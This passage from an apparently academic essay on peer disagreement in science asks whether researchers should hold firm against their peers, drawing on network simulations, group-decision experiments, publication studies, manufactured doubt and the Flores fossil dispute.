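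Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials, each with two groups working on the same problem from the same starting points. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of twenty. In the fully connected group, participants saw the group's four best models. In the sparse group, they saw only the models of four fixed neighbors. After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69 percent better. By the end, the sparse groups had the better model in all eight trials. Their best model was 20 percent better on average. In four trials it was the best possible model, which no fully connected group found.

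Participants in both kinds of groups spent about the same share of their turns exploring, so more exploration does not explain why the sparse groups did better. In the fully connected groups, 64 percent of participants copied the best available model in the first round, so most of their later exploration started from the same place. The sparse groups tried 36 percent more distinct models. Stubbornness does not explain their success either, because the software automatically restored the previous version if a change made a model worse, and participants could not stick with a less successful idea out of conviction.

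These results suggest that the two vaccine teams could keep their approaches different by sharing findings less often, without Ruth having to hold on to a credence of 0.7. Brackbill and Centola recommend fewer meetings and smaller working groups if an organization can't reward people for keeping different solutions, even inferior ones. But their participants, like the researchers in the landscape models, got exact results immediately, so the experiment doesn't measure what a field with noisy data would lose by sharing less of it.

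### Why the experiments disagree

The conflicting results may partly reflect differences in how people learn from others. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups in ten networks and produced either result by changing the learning rule. Sparse networks did better when people copied the most successful person they could see. Well-connected networks did better when people adopted the solution most of their contacts used, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* explains. Following the majority slows convergence even when everyone is in contact, because people don't adopt a new solution as soon as somebody finds it.

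In a more recent simulation, *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), simulated people with different skills can either copy a better solution or work together to find one that neither could have found alone. Often, groups that only copied did worse than the same people working independently. Sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, but highly connected networks did better when people mostly collaborated.

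This distinction is useful for thinking about peer disagreement. If Ruth meets her colleagues and simply adopts their method, the group loses an approach. But if they use the meeting to find out why they read the trial data differently, they might design an experiment nobody had thought of. The danger comes from copying, which a community could discourage without discouraging people from listening to each other. Both studies are simulations, though, and they offer possible explanations of the experimental results without showing which one is right.

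### Groups that disagree before they talk

Experiments on small-group decisions come closer to testing differences in opinion. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member received different information, and any one member's share made the best candidate look worse than another. A group could identify the best candidate only by combining its members' information.

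When all three members initially favored the same wrong candidate, the group almost never found the right one. Groups whose members favored different candidates did significantly better, even when all of them were wrong. They did better still when one member already favored the right candidate. Groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensively and less one-sidedly, which accounted for much of their advantage.

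Disagreement helped even when everyone in the group started out wrong, so the benefit in those groups can't have come from a member who knew the answer and refused to give in. It came from people sharing information that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The members then had to change their minds, because the group would have failed to reach the right decision if all three had held firm to the end.

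The experiment therefore supports having different opinions at the start of a discussion, but gives little support for keeping them afterwards. Ruth's case also differs from the experiment because her colleagues have all read the same papers, so they have much less hidden information to share. A discussion might still reveal differences in how they interpret the data, but the experiment did not test that.

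None of these experiments isolates the effect of firm belief. To do that, researchers would have to give groups the same data and the same amount of contact, tell members what their peers thought, and vary only whether members revised their opinions in response. They would also have to let members choose what to investigate next, because according to premise 2 the damage occurs through those choices.

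### Publication records

Data on real scientific communities have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They cover many scientists working on problems that matter to them, but nobody assigned the scientists to their communities at random, and publications do not record how confident the scientists were.

In *Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results* (2019), Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans compared published claims about how drugs affect the activity of particular genes with the results of a large automated testing program. Claims that had appeared in a single paper agreed with the tests 19 percent more often than expected by chance. Claims supported by several papers agreed about 45 percent more often than expected by chance.

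Danchev and colleagues then looked more closely at 2,493 claims that had at least two published findings. Claims from centralized communities, where the same authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods, were less likely to hold up than claims from more independent teams using a wider range of methods. A natural explanation is that people who share methods and coauthors also share mistakes, so a second paper from the same circle adds less evidence than it seems to. This result supports varied methods and independent work, but it does not show that the independent teams were more steadfast, since they may well have agreed with one another from the beginning.

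Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied the influence of leading scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth gains acceptance when its opponents die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared the areas they had worked in with similar areas whose eminent scientists had survived.

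After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8.6 percent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars could have blocked rivals directly by controlling journals or grants. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive, and that close-knit former collaborators could keep them away even afterwards.

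These findings fit the idea that fields benefit from new approaches, but they complicate the case for holding firm. A field's leader can be as persistent as a lone dissenter like Ruth, and if that keeps outsiders away, the field ends up with fewer approaches. We can't tell from the data whether the stars' convictions kept outsiders away, since a famous scientist with an open mind might also discourage competitors. But advice to hold firm would apply to stars too, and they have far more influence than Ruth over what other people work on.

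## When dissent harms a research community

According to premise 3 of the argument for holding firm, researchers who hold firm preserve the division of labor without causing unacceptable harm. The harms discussed so far have mostly been delay and wasted effort. The exception was Zollman's stubborn communities with few links, which stayed divided because their members saw too little data. But a community can also split permanently when everyone sees all the data, and some dissenters make it harder for other people to do research at all.

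Dissent is useful when it helps a community learn something it would otherwise have missed or learned later. Lasting polarization, in which groups within a community hold opposing beliefs and no longer respond to each other's evidence, can occur among honest and careful people. Obstructive dissent slows research, for example by forcing scientists to keep responding to objections they have already answered. A single company can obstruct research without persuading any scientists.

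### How honest researchers split for good

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks, and a short course of antibiotics often treats it. Some doctors think the infection can persist after that and prescribe antibiotics for much longer. Most doctors attribute lingering symptoms to other causes, and point to randomized trials in which long treatment had no benefit. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) note that both sides read the same articles and seem to want to help patients. But critics of long treatment regard the doctors who prescribe it as quacks, and those doctors suspect their critics of serving industry.

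To see how this could happen, O'Connor and Weatherall changed one feature of Zollman's 2007 bandit model. Everyone still sees everyone's results, but researchers are less sure of a colleague's report the further that colleague's credence is from their own. Suppose the two credences differ by d. O'Connor and Weatherall state their rule in terms of the probability that the reported result really occurred, but it simplifies to

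new credence = (1 − w) × (credence if she fully trusted the report) + w × (old credence),

where w is m × d, up to a maximum of 1. The constant m measures how quickly distrust grows with disagreement. If m is 0, everyone trusts everyone. If m is 2, researchers ignore all data from anyone whose credence differs from theirs by 0.5 or more.

Suppose m is 2, and Ruth and her colleagues know that the whole-parasite method works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. Ruth, who starts at 0.7, tries it ten times and gets seven successes, which raises her credence to 0.92. If her colleagues fully trusted her data, they would go from 0.3 to 0.68 and start testing the method themselves. But they begin 0.4 away from her, so w is 0.8 and they rise only to 0.38. Her first result moved everyone in the right direction, but the gap is now more than 0.5, so her colleagues ignore her next results completely.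 If those results stay good, Ruth will become almost certain that her method is better while the other nine remain at 0.38.

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 researchers, running each of many combinations of settings 1,000 times. Half of the runs ended in a permanent split, 40 percent in agreement on the better method and 10 percent in agreement on the worse one. They warn that these percentages depend on the settings they chose. Permanent splits require m to be above 1, because otherwise even researchers with very different credences influence each other somewhat. At m = 1 the groups always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long as groups without distrust. Higher values produced more splits and left a larger share of researchers favoring the worse method. Splits were less common when the difference between the methods was big, but when distrust was strong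 enough, nearly every group still split.

In another version, researchers could distrust a distant colleague so much that they treated her good results as evidence against her method. This made splits slightly more common and usually left more people with false beliefs. Zollman observes that several quite different models of trust lead to polarization in much the same way, through groups whose members trust each other but not outsiders. He also says that many large-scale predictions of network models remain untested.

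### Disagreements that spread to other questions

Researchers usually disagree about more than one thing. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended the model to people who investigate two unrelated questions and base their trust on both. If two people's credences differ by a on one question and by b on the other, the distance between them is

d = √(a² + b²).

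Suppose Ruth and a colleague are 0.4 apart on the vaccines and 0.7 apart on whether a drug helps people who are already infected. Their overall distance is about 0.81. With m at 2, they ignore each other's data on both questions from the start. If vaccines had been the only subject, they would have paid some attention to each other's data.

The simulated communities tended to form factions whose members agreed with each other on both questions, even though the answer to one had no bearing on the other. This also happened with three questions. Stronger distrust again meant fewer true beliefs, except that when a community was already split on one question, slight distrust modestly increased the share of true beliefs about the other, probably because slower learning preserved transient diversity. The benefit disappeared once distrust was strong enough to make the division permanent.

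These results depend on how people combine their disagreements. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that if researchers based their trust on whichever question they agreed about most, having more questions to compare could bring them together.

### Ignoring opinions and ignoring data

Like the steadfast researchers in Justin and colleagues' simulations, O'Connor and Weatherall's researchers don't move toward one another's opinions. But they also use those opinions to decide whose data to believe, which is why their communities split. Holding firm therefore doesn't directly cause polarization. If Ruth's nine colleagues ignored her opinion but trusted her data, her first ten trials would bring all their credences to 0.68. If all ten researchers had averaged their credences beforehand, no disagreement would have caused distrust, but with a credence of 0.34, none of them would have run the trials.

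In practice, it may be hard to ignore people's opinions without also discounting their data. Someone who holds firm needs to explain why her peers disagree. A convenient explanation is that they are bad at judging evidence, which would also be a reason to doubt the evidence they produce. O'Connor and Weatherall think it is often reasonable to judge people's reliability by their beliefs. If your uncle believes that quartz in the ground will align your aura, you have good reason to be wary of his documents about a political conspiracy.

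Someone who accepts that her colleagues are peers cannot reason this way, and Christensen's rule against dismissing peers on the basis of the disputed opinion also forbids it. Premise 3 therefore needs the further condition that those who hold firm keep learning from their opponents' data.

### Manufactured doubt

That condition would be dangerous if some of the data came from people trying to mislead. In 1954, the heads of major tobacco companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking. It spread misleading results selected to influence people's beliefs. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that their model leaves out such cases. They cite simulations by Holman and Bruner in which one researcher always produces biased results, and the others do better if they can give less weight to sources whose data look improbable.

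O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's, instead of distrusting people for their beliefs. This seems much fairer to dissenters. But it only works if several groups test the same thing, so it would not help Ruth's colleagues if she were the only person running whole-parasite trials.

Dissent can do other harm besides spreading misleading data. Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* that it can hold back research by overwhelming scientists with unhelpful objections and by making them afraid to study certain topics or defend their conclusions. In 2005, after a newspaper reported criticisms of the climate scientist Michael Mann's temperature records, the US congressman Joe Barton demanded details of Mann's funding, data, computer code and research history. One of the critical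 papers had used an incorrect version of the data. Mann later wrote that responding to Barton's demand took a great deal of time and required legal advice.

Knowing whether dissenters are sincere is not enough to tell whether their dissent is harmful. Biddle and Leuschner accept that dissent is probably harmful if its motives are purely political or financial, but such motives are hard to prove, and some sincere dissenters obstruct research too. Mixed motives can even be useful, as with Kitcher's prize-seekers.

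### Can a community identify harmful dissent?

A good test should count the tobacco companies' research as harmful without condemning an honest minority, such as the aerosol scientists of 2020. *Scientific Disagreements, Fast Science and Higher-Order Evidence* (Friedman and Šešelja, 2023) describes how 239 doctors, epidemiologists, engineers and aerosol specialists published a commentary that July arguing that COVID-19 was probably spreading through the air. The World Health Organization (WHO) thought this likely only during certain medical procedures. In October it accepted that airborne transmission was happening elsewhere too.

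The philosopher Helen Longino has proposed that productive criticism requires four things of a community: public venues for criticism, members who respond to it, some shared standards, and equality of intellectual authority, with allowance for differences in expertise. The aerosol scientists do well on these conditions, since they published in a leading journal, answered objections and appealed to standards that the WHO also accepted. Research funded by the tobacco industry helped sustain doubts about the harms of smoking for about fifty years, which looks like a clear failure to respond to criticism. But a company that keeps funding new studies can always claim that it is responding, and Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, asks who is to judge whether dissenters have responded and when everyone else may stop engaging with them.

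The requirement to respond to criticism is also ambiguous about holding firm. If it means changing one's mind when most peers remain unconvinced, Ruth violates it merely by staying at 0.7. If it means only giving a reply, a tobacco company can satisfy it. Something in between seems right, such as granting specific points and running the tests that critics ask for, but deciding whether someone has done this takes judgment. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, conclude that neither responsiveness to criticism nor shared standards identifies the dissent that deserves a hearing.

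Biddle and Leuschner base their own test on inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Miller sets out their four conditions, which together are enough to make dissent harmful, and applies them to tobacco. The last column applies them to the aerosol scientists.

| Condition | Tobacco industry research | Aerosol scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would cause severe harm | Yes, illness and death among smokers and those around them | Probably not, mainly unnecessary spending on ventilation and masks |
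| The dissenting research violates established standards | Yes | No, it cited published studies and admitted the gaps |
| The research protects producers at the public's expense | Yes, it protected tobacco profits | No, it called for more protection of the public |
| Different people bear the producers' risks and the public's | Yes | The research favored no producer |

The test gets both cases right, but it misses some harmful dissent. As Miller reports, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, are acting against the interests of drug companies. These dissenters don't meet the condition about protecting producers, yet HIV denial did damage by shaping public health policy in South Africa under President Thabo Mbeki. Such cases make the test less useful, but they don't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who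 never said that all harmful dissent meets their conditions.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object that scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard. One group may discard as noise a pattern that another considers important. This is a serious problem for honest disputes between peers, though some violations are obvious. In one of Miller's examples, almost all the ladybugs that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. The industry researcher then ran another experiment, stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybugs.

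Miller's own test counts dissent as inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, if it distributes the risks of error unfairly, or if it uses standards of evidence that make meaningful results impossible or rule out unwelcome ones. By this test, the tobacco industry's dissent was inappropriate and the aerosol scientists' was not. HIV denial also counts as inappropriate, but only after someone decides whether treating or not treating patients is the greater risk, which is what the two sides dispute. Miller would rely on the view more likely to be based on knowledge, as shown by varied evidence and agreement among people with different backgrounds and interests. That works well against HIV denial but is less helpful for a new minority view, because its supporters may not have had time to collect varied evidence or persuade different kinds of people.

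Even a reliable test would not settle what to do about harmful dissent. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, call targeting it "misguided and dangerous". Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, replies that leaving it alone can be misguided and dangerous too, and that targeting it is sometimes the best option. Targeting dissent can also lead to false accusations, which *On allegations of invasive species denialism* warns can reduce public trust in science. The paper adds that it can be hard to tell denial from legitimate criticism when the critics come from another discipline. Many of the aerosol scientists were engineers or others from outside infectious disease research, so a community quick to suspect outsiders might have dismissed them.

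The safest targets are therefore specific acts, such as hiding unfavorable results or harassing researchers, which people can identify without settling the scientific question. Ruth does neither when she stays at 0.7 and continues her trials.

### When a decision can't wait

Most researchers can leave a question open while they collect more evidence. Friedman and Šešelja use the term "fast science" for research where policymakers urgently need to accept or reject a hypothesis and delay could cause serious harm. In such cases, they argue, decision-makers should give weight to higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the question or is placed to judge it. Disagreement among experts is evidence of this kind. It is stronger when there are many experts, they know the relevant subject, they have varied backgrounds and their views come from a reliable source.

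More than 300 people signed a 2015 statement denying that there was a scientific consensus on the safety of genetically modified crops, but they included legal scholars and others with no expertise in food safety. The aerosol commentary was much stronger on all of these criteria except the number of signatures. The WHO considered the direct evidence for airborne spread weak, partly because nobody had managed to grow the virus from air samples. The commentary admitted that the evidence was incomplete, but said the same was true of the evidence for spread by large droplets and contaminated surfaces. Friedman and Šešelja conclude that the WHO should at least have mentioned precautions against airborne spread in July, even if it found the direct evidence unconvincing.

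This conclusion is easier to accept now that we know the aerosol scientists were right. The commentary showed that 239 experts disagreed with the WHO, but not how many equally qualified experts agreed with it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a position similar to the WHO's until the autumn. Friedman and Šešelja accept that this counted in the WHO's favor, but they don't think it canceled out the commentary.

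Their case is stronger for cheap precautions than for expensive ones. Suppose better ventilation costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if a virus is airborne. It is then worth paying for at any credence above 0.05 that the virus is airborne. An official whose credence is 0.03 would do nothing. If the disagreement of 239 experts raised it only to 0.1, he should improve the ventilation, even though he would still think they are probably wrong. If the ventilation cost 15 units, his credence would have to be above 0.75. Holding firm can therefore do a lot of harm when a small change in credence would justify a cheap precaution.

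Dissenters can continue their research after a community has acted. During an outbreak, a health ministry might have to order the protein vaccine while Ruth continued her trials. According to *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis*, some scholars want expert committees to publish minority reports, much as the US Supreme Court publishes dissenting opinions. Ruth's reasons would then be on record if the protein vaccine failed.

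Publicizing dissent can also weaken public support for policies. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment in which support for environmental policies fell when people read that 80 percent of scientists agreed, instead of 98 percent. A minority report should therefore state how many of the experts support it, so that readers don't mistake one dissenter in ten for an evenly divided field.

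## From the community's benefit to the individual's belief

Suppose the argument's first three premises hold for Ruth's group. Nobody can afford exploratory trials, Ruth will keep testing the whole-parasite method only while she thinks it is better, and she learns from her colleagues' data as well as her own. Her firm belief then does the community some good. According to premise 4, this gives her a reason to stay at 0.7, although her evidence, including the opinions of nine peers, supports something closer to 0.34.

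### The Independence Thesis

Philosophers and economists have often argued that rational people can form an irrational group, as in Kitcher's phlogiston story, and that irrational people can form a rational one. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks call these two claims together the independence thesis, and *The Independence Thesis* (2011) proves a version of each in a bandit model. They count a researcher's method as good in isolation if her chance of using the best approach tends to 1 when she works alone. A set of methods is good for a group if the same holds for every member when they share results.

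A method that works well for an individual can fail in a group. Suppose a researcher normally uses the approach with the best record, but in round n explores by picking one at random with probability 1/n. Alone, she explores about ten times in the first 10,000 rounds, and the total grows without limit, so she eventually discovers any mistake. Now suppose k researchers, including her, share results, and each explores with probability 1/nᵏ because colleagues supply more data. In a group of ten, this probability falls to 1/1,024 by the second round. The chance that any of the ten ever explores again after the first round is about 1 percent, so if early bad luck makes the better approach look worse, they may never return to it.

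The opposite result can arise when each researcher has a favorite approach, which she uses in round n with probability 1/n. The rest of the time she uses whatever has done best so far. A researcher working alone can easily get stuck on an inferior approach. If Ruth's first trial of the whole-parasite method succeeds, she may never try the protein method. But a group in which every approach is somebody's favorite will find the best one. Ruth keeps returning to the whole-parasite method, so her colleagues learn from her results if it is the best, and she learns from theirs if the protein method is.

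Mayo-Wilson and colleagues think this supports the old idea that some rigidity can help a community even when it would hurt a scientist working alone. The rigidity is mild, though, since Ruth has to return to her favorite only about ten times in 10,000 rounds. The rule also constrains only what she does. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues model researchers' choices without assuming anything about their beliefs, so Ruth could follow the rule at any credence.

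Her method isn't obviously irrational, either. It would fail if she were alone, but her colleagues test the other approach and tell her what they find. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge skepticism about claims that real groups succeed even though their members are irrational. They reinterpret one prominent example, in which people follow the choices of those who went before them, as a form of cooperation. The Independence Thesis is therefore compatible with premise 4 but gives it little support.

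### The small skeletons of Flores

De Cruz and De Smedt (2013), in *The value of epistemic disagreement in scientific practice*, argue for something closer to premise 4. They accept that a benefit to the community does not settle what an individual should believe. But they claim that sustained disagreement also helps individual scientists reach their own goals, such as getting more evidence, and that this gives them a rational motive for sticking to their beliefs.

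Their example is a dispute about bones that excavators found in 2003 in a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. The most complete skeleton belonged to an adult about 1.06 meters tall, with a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. The excavators announced a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, whose ancestors had evolved to be smaller on the island, as elephants and hippopotamuses have on other islands. Critics thought the bones came from modern humans with a growth disorder. Both sides had relevant training, published in leading journals and could study the same remains, and nobody could extract DNA to settle the matter.

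De Cruz and De Smedt find three benefits in the dispute:

- **New evidence.** Supporters of the new species pointed to its primitive wrist bones. Critics answered that a thyroid disorder could produce such wrists, so the supporters compared the skeletons with people who had the disorder and reported that the skulls and feet didn't match.
- **A second look at old assumptions.** Critics had argued that the brain was too small for a dwarfed species. This led other researchers to study dwarfed hippopotamuses, and they found that brains do not shrink with bodies in the simple way that everyone had assumed.
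- **Less confirmation bias.** Each camp noticed evidence that the other had overlooked, and accused the other of cherry-picking without seeing the same fault in itself.

De Cruz and De Smedt add that scientists who defer or suspend judgment get much less of these benefits. But they have no comparison to support this, because both camps in their example held firm. Someone with a credence of 0.5 could have measured hippopotamus skulls too, as the objection from Justin and colleagues implies.

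The outcome also makes it harder to say that holding firm was good for each scientist. De Cruz and De Smedt had written that older fossils of the same kind would be decisive. In 2016 researchers described fossils from another site on Flores that were just as small and about 700,000 years old. Most specialists now accept the new species. The critics had pushed their opponents into doing better work, but most of the benefit went to other people, and the critics who held firm spent over a decade confident of something that was probably false.

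### Lougheed's argument from the benefits to inquiry

Lougheed, in *Disagreement and Change of View*, builds on a suggestion by the philosopher Catherine Elgin and defends a similar conclusion in more detail. He grants, for the sake of argument, that conciliationists are otherwise right. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- A researcher who keeps defending a disputed belief is likely to learn things that she would otherwise miss.
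- In the long run, she gains more knowledge in this way than she loses.
- The prospect of this gain can justify her belief now, even if the gain never comes.
- She may therefore keep the belief when a peer disagrees, until she has reasons that ought to convince her that it is mistaken.

Lougheed supports the first step partly with the economist Scott Page's work on problem solving, which identifies conditions under which a diverse group outperforms a group of individually better problem solvers. But diversity in Page's models means differences in how people picture a problem and search for solutions. Ruth and a colleague could differ in both ways and still have the same credence.

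The second step does not fit Lougheed's best-known case. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor, suspected that medical students who had examined corpses were giving women a deadly fever during childbirth. He made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the fever rate in his division fell to 1.27 percent. Most of the profession rejected his explanation, and he eventually had a mental breakdown. Lougheed requires that the individual researcher benefit in the long run, because he thinks nobody should sacrifice her own grasp of the truth for the community's. Yet Lougheed concedes that persistence turned out badly for Semmelweis and that the medical community got the long-term benefit. Semmelweis already had the truth about hand washing, so mainly other people stood to learn from his persistence. The drop in fever that he saw in his division was also excellent evidence,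 even if his colleagues refused to count it.

The last step keeps the argument from excusing dogmatism, but a conciliationist thinks that the disagreement of nine peers is itself a reason that ought to convince Ruth she is probably mistaken. If the conciliationist is right, she has to give way immediately. Lougheed therefore needs to exclude peer disagreement as a reason of this kind, and his only ground for doing so is the third step, that future benefits can outweigh what the evidence supports today.

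### How arguing for one's own side divides the work

*Disagreement and motivated reasoning* (Hallsson 2018) and Hallsson's joint work with Klemens Kappel start from people's familiar tendency to look harder for arguments that support their own view, and for flaws in arguments against it. This is likely to lead to error when someone thinks alone, but in a group that disagrees it divides the work, because each side searches for arguments the other would have missed. Hallsson and Kappel argue that the resulting improvement in everyone's beliefs can give a person an epistemic reason to stay confident, which is a reason based on truth and knowledge rather than, say, money or reputation.

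A well-known puzzle shows how this works. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people pick E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break it. Matheson, in *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief*, cites an experiment with this puzzle by David Moshman and Molly Geil. The puzzle was solved by 9.4 percent of people who worked alone, 70 percent of those who worked in groups, and 80 percent of those who first chose an answer alone and then debated it in a group.

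Matheson also cites an experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which groups with real disagreement did better than groups where someone played devil's advocate. This is the best evidence so far that sincere belief contributes something an assigned role does not.

However, these benefits depend on people changing their minds. If about one in ten of the people who later debated the puzzle had started with the right answer, like those who only worked alone, most of the 80 percent must have defended their first choice until they heard a better argument, then abandoned it. This supports staying confident during a discussion, but Ruth and her colleagues have already had theirs, and the nine still disagree with her. If they have run out of new arguments, the division of work among them brings no further benefit, although a new trial could change that.

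### The trade-off objection

Lougheed, like Hallsson and Kappel, counts a belief's consequences in its favor. Selim Berker objected in 2013 to theories of knowledge that do this, and traced the objection to a 1981 paper by Roderick Firth. Suppose a scientist has weighed the evidence about God and become an atheist, and a religious foundation will fund her research only if she believes in God. She is a poor liar, but if she could make herself believe, the grant would lead her to thousands of new truths in her own field. The belief would still be irrational, and a larger grant would not make it more rational.

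Ruth seems to be in the same position. If her evidence supports a probability of 0.34, the discoveries that would follow from her believing it was 0.7 don't make the whole-parasite method any more likely to work.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn replied in 2014 on behalf of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Believing whatever a funder wants is not such a process. The truths that the scientist later discovers come from her laboratory work, so they do not count in favor of her belief in God. This is a good defense of reliabilism, but it doesn't help premise 4, because it ignores the later benefits that the premise relies on. Reliabilism may even count against Ruth. When two peers contradict each other, at most one is right, so a habit of keeping one's own view when peers disagree can't produce true beliefs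 more than half the time on average. For the two students who tracked their homework answers, the habit produced true beliefs 40 percent of the time.

A reply better suited to disagreement is that the loss and the gain concern the same question. The atheist gives up accuracy about God to gain truths about something else, whereas a person in a dispute between peers, as Matheson points out, stays confident about a claim in order to find out whether that same claim is true. Hallsson and Kappel also defend this kind of trade, which is much less strange than Berker's. We don't object when someone accepts pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain later, but we would object if she made a stranger suffer for her benefit.

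I find no such defense for the part of the argument that concerns the community.

When Ruth's nine colleagues become more accurate because she was less accurate, they gain and she loses. Premise 4 is about the community's gain.

Pluralists about rationality accept the objection but limit its scope. Matthew Kopec holds that a belief is rational relative to a goal, and that people have several goals about truth and knowledge. Matheson separates the goal of having true beliefs now from that of having them in the long run. Conciliation serves the first goal, while holding firm may serve the second. He allows that there may be no further answer about what to believe overall. He adds that a belief with only long-run support lacks the kind of justification that knowledge requires.

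Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, makes a similar distinction using his own experience. He and his brother compete at working out square roots in their heads, and he suspends judgment when their answers differ. But when he disagrees with an equally able friend about philosophy, he sticks to his view. Everett thinks both responses are rational. The first follows a principle of probability, under which he weighs all the evidence, including other people's opinions. The second follows a principle of autonomy, under which he weighs only the arguments themselves. But he says that a person who had to bet her life on a disputed fact should typically give her peers' opinions about as much weight as her own. Under this pluralism, Ruth can therefore keep 0.7 as her judgment of the arguments alone, but she should not use that number when a decision depends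 on which vaccine works.

### Believing for the community's sake

Premise 4 also has to give Ruth a reason that she can act on. Suppose she accepts the argument and tells herself, "My evidence supports 0.34, but the community needs someone at 0.7." She still thinks the chances are 0.34. People usually can't change a belief just because a different one would be useful. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that the earth is flat, you could pretend, but you would have trouble believing it.

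She might manage it indirectly, by avoiding her colleagues or forgetting why she became so confident. She would then hold firm only because she had lost sight of her reason for doing so. A community can still be lucky to have stubborn members, much as Kitcher's imaginary ruler would prefer some chemists to be less clear-headed. The ruler has a reason to be pleased with such chemists, but they can't use the community's benefit as a reason for their own beliefs.

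Everett's account makes this problem more pressing, because he argues that a dissenter needs sincere conviction to argue well and to put up with years of rejection or ridicule. If he is right, the community benefits from a conviction that its members cannot adopt just because it would benefit the community.

### Who should pay for the exploration?

Even if Ruth could choose her credence, she might prefer that someone else hold firm. Economists say people free-ride when they enjoy a shared benefit and leave the burden to others. This can happen with knowledge as well as money.

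A common way to measure inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the right credence is p and a researcher has credence c, her expected error is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

If p is 0.34, a researcher with a credence of 0.34 has an expected error of about 0.22, while Ruth, with a credence of 0.7, has one of about 0.35. Holding firm therefore adds about 0.13 to her expected error until the trials end. Suppose her persistence gives the community a 50 percent chance of settling the question, which would reduce everyone's error to zero. That chance lowers each of the ten researchers' expected error after the trials by about 0.11. If errors before and after the trials matter equally, Ruth loses slightly overall, while her nine colleagues gain about 1.0 in total.

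The community should want Ruth to hold firm, but Lougheed's standard requires that the individual benefit, and by that standard she shouldn't. If her persistence gave a 60 percent chance of settling the question, she would benefit very slightly. She would still do better if a colleague held firm instead, and the same is true of each of the others. If all ten care only about their own accuracy, each will wait for someone else to hold firm.

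Kitcher's prizes solve a similar problem for work, since a funder can pay Ruth to run trials and check that she has run them. But nobody can check that her credence is really 0.7, and paying her to hold that credence would put her in the position of Berker's atheist. The free-riding problem is therefore easier to solve if the community asks its members to explore without asking them to hold particular credences.

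### Keeping expert agreement informative

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén gives a different reason for experts to think for themselves. People outside a field often take experts' agreement as a sign that a claim is true, but that agreement is much weaker evidence if the experts reached it by deferring to one another. Dellsén argues that experts should therefore judge questions in their field on the evidence and arguments, without adjusting their views to fit their colleagues'.

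Suppose each of ten experts is right 70 percent of the time, their errors are unrelated, and an official starts with no opinion. If six experts favor the protein vaccine and four the whole-parasite vaccine, the official should be about 84 percent confident in the protein vaccine. If all ten favor it, he should be more than 99.9 percent confident. Now suppose the experts confer first and everyone adopts the majority's view. The official hears ten votes for the protein vaccine whether the experts began split six to four or unanimous, and he can't tell which.

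Some remaining disagreement can even be reassuring. The Extinct blog post *Why disagree?* mentions Dellsén's argument that dissent about climate change may be a sign of a trustworthy community. When a few people dissent, it is more likely that the others were also free to disagree and chose not to.

This benefits the public and doesn't require anyone to be stubborn about evidence, but it does depend on what experts report. Ruth could tell the official that from her own reading of the data she puts the whole-parasite method at 0.7, and that after hearing from nine peers she would bet on it at only 0.34. He would then have her independent judgment, and she would not have to ignore her peers' views. Publishing both numbers would also make it easier to avoid counting the same opinion twice, which misled the groups in Assaad's simulations.

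### Which versions of premise 4 survive

Premise 4 is false if it means that the community's benefit makes 0.7 a reasonable estimate of the chance that the whole-parasite method will work. Suppose a health ministry could order only one vaccine and asked Ruth which was more likely to work. An answer based on 0.7 would mislead the ministry, however much her confidence had helped the field.

A version limited to discussion is more plausible. While Ruth and her colleagues are still finding new arguments, she may have a reason to keep defending her view with some conviction, because doing so will probably make her own belief about the same question more accurate in the end. She would still have to give way to better arguments, and the reason would no longer apply once the discussion ended. Dellsén's argument supports a further duty to form an independent judgment and make it public, which Ruth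 can fulfill whether or not she conciliates afterward.

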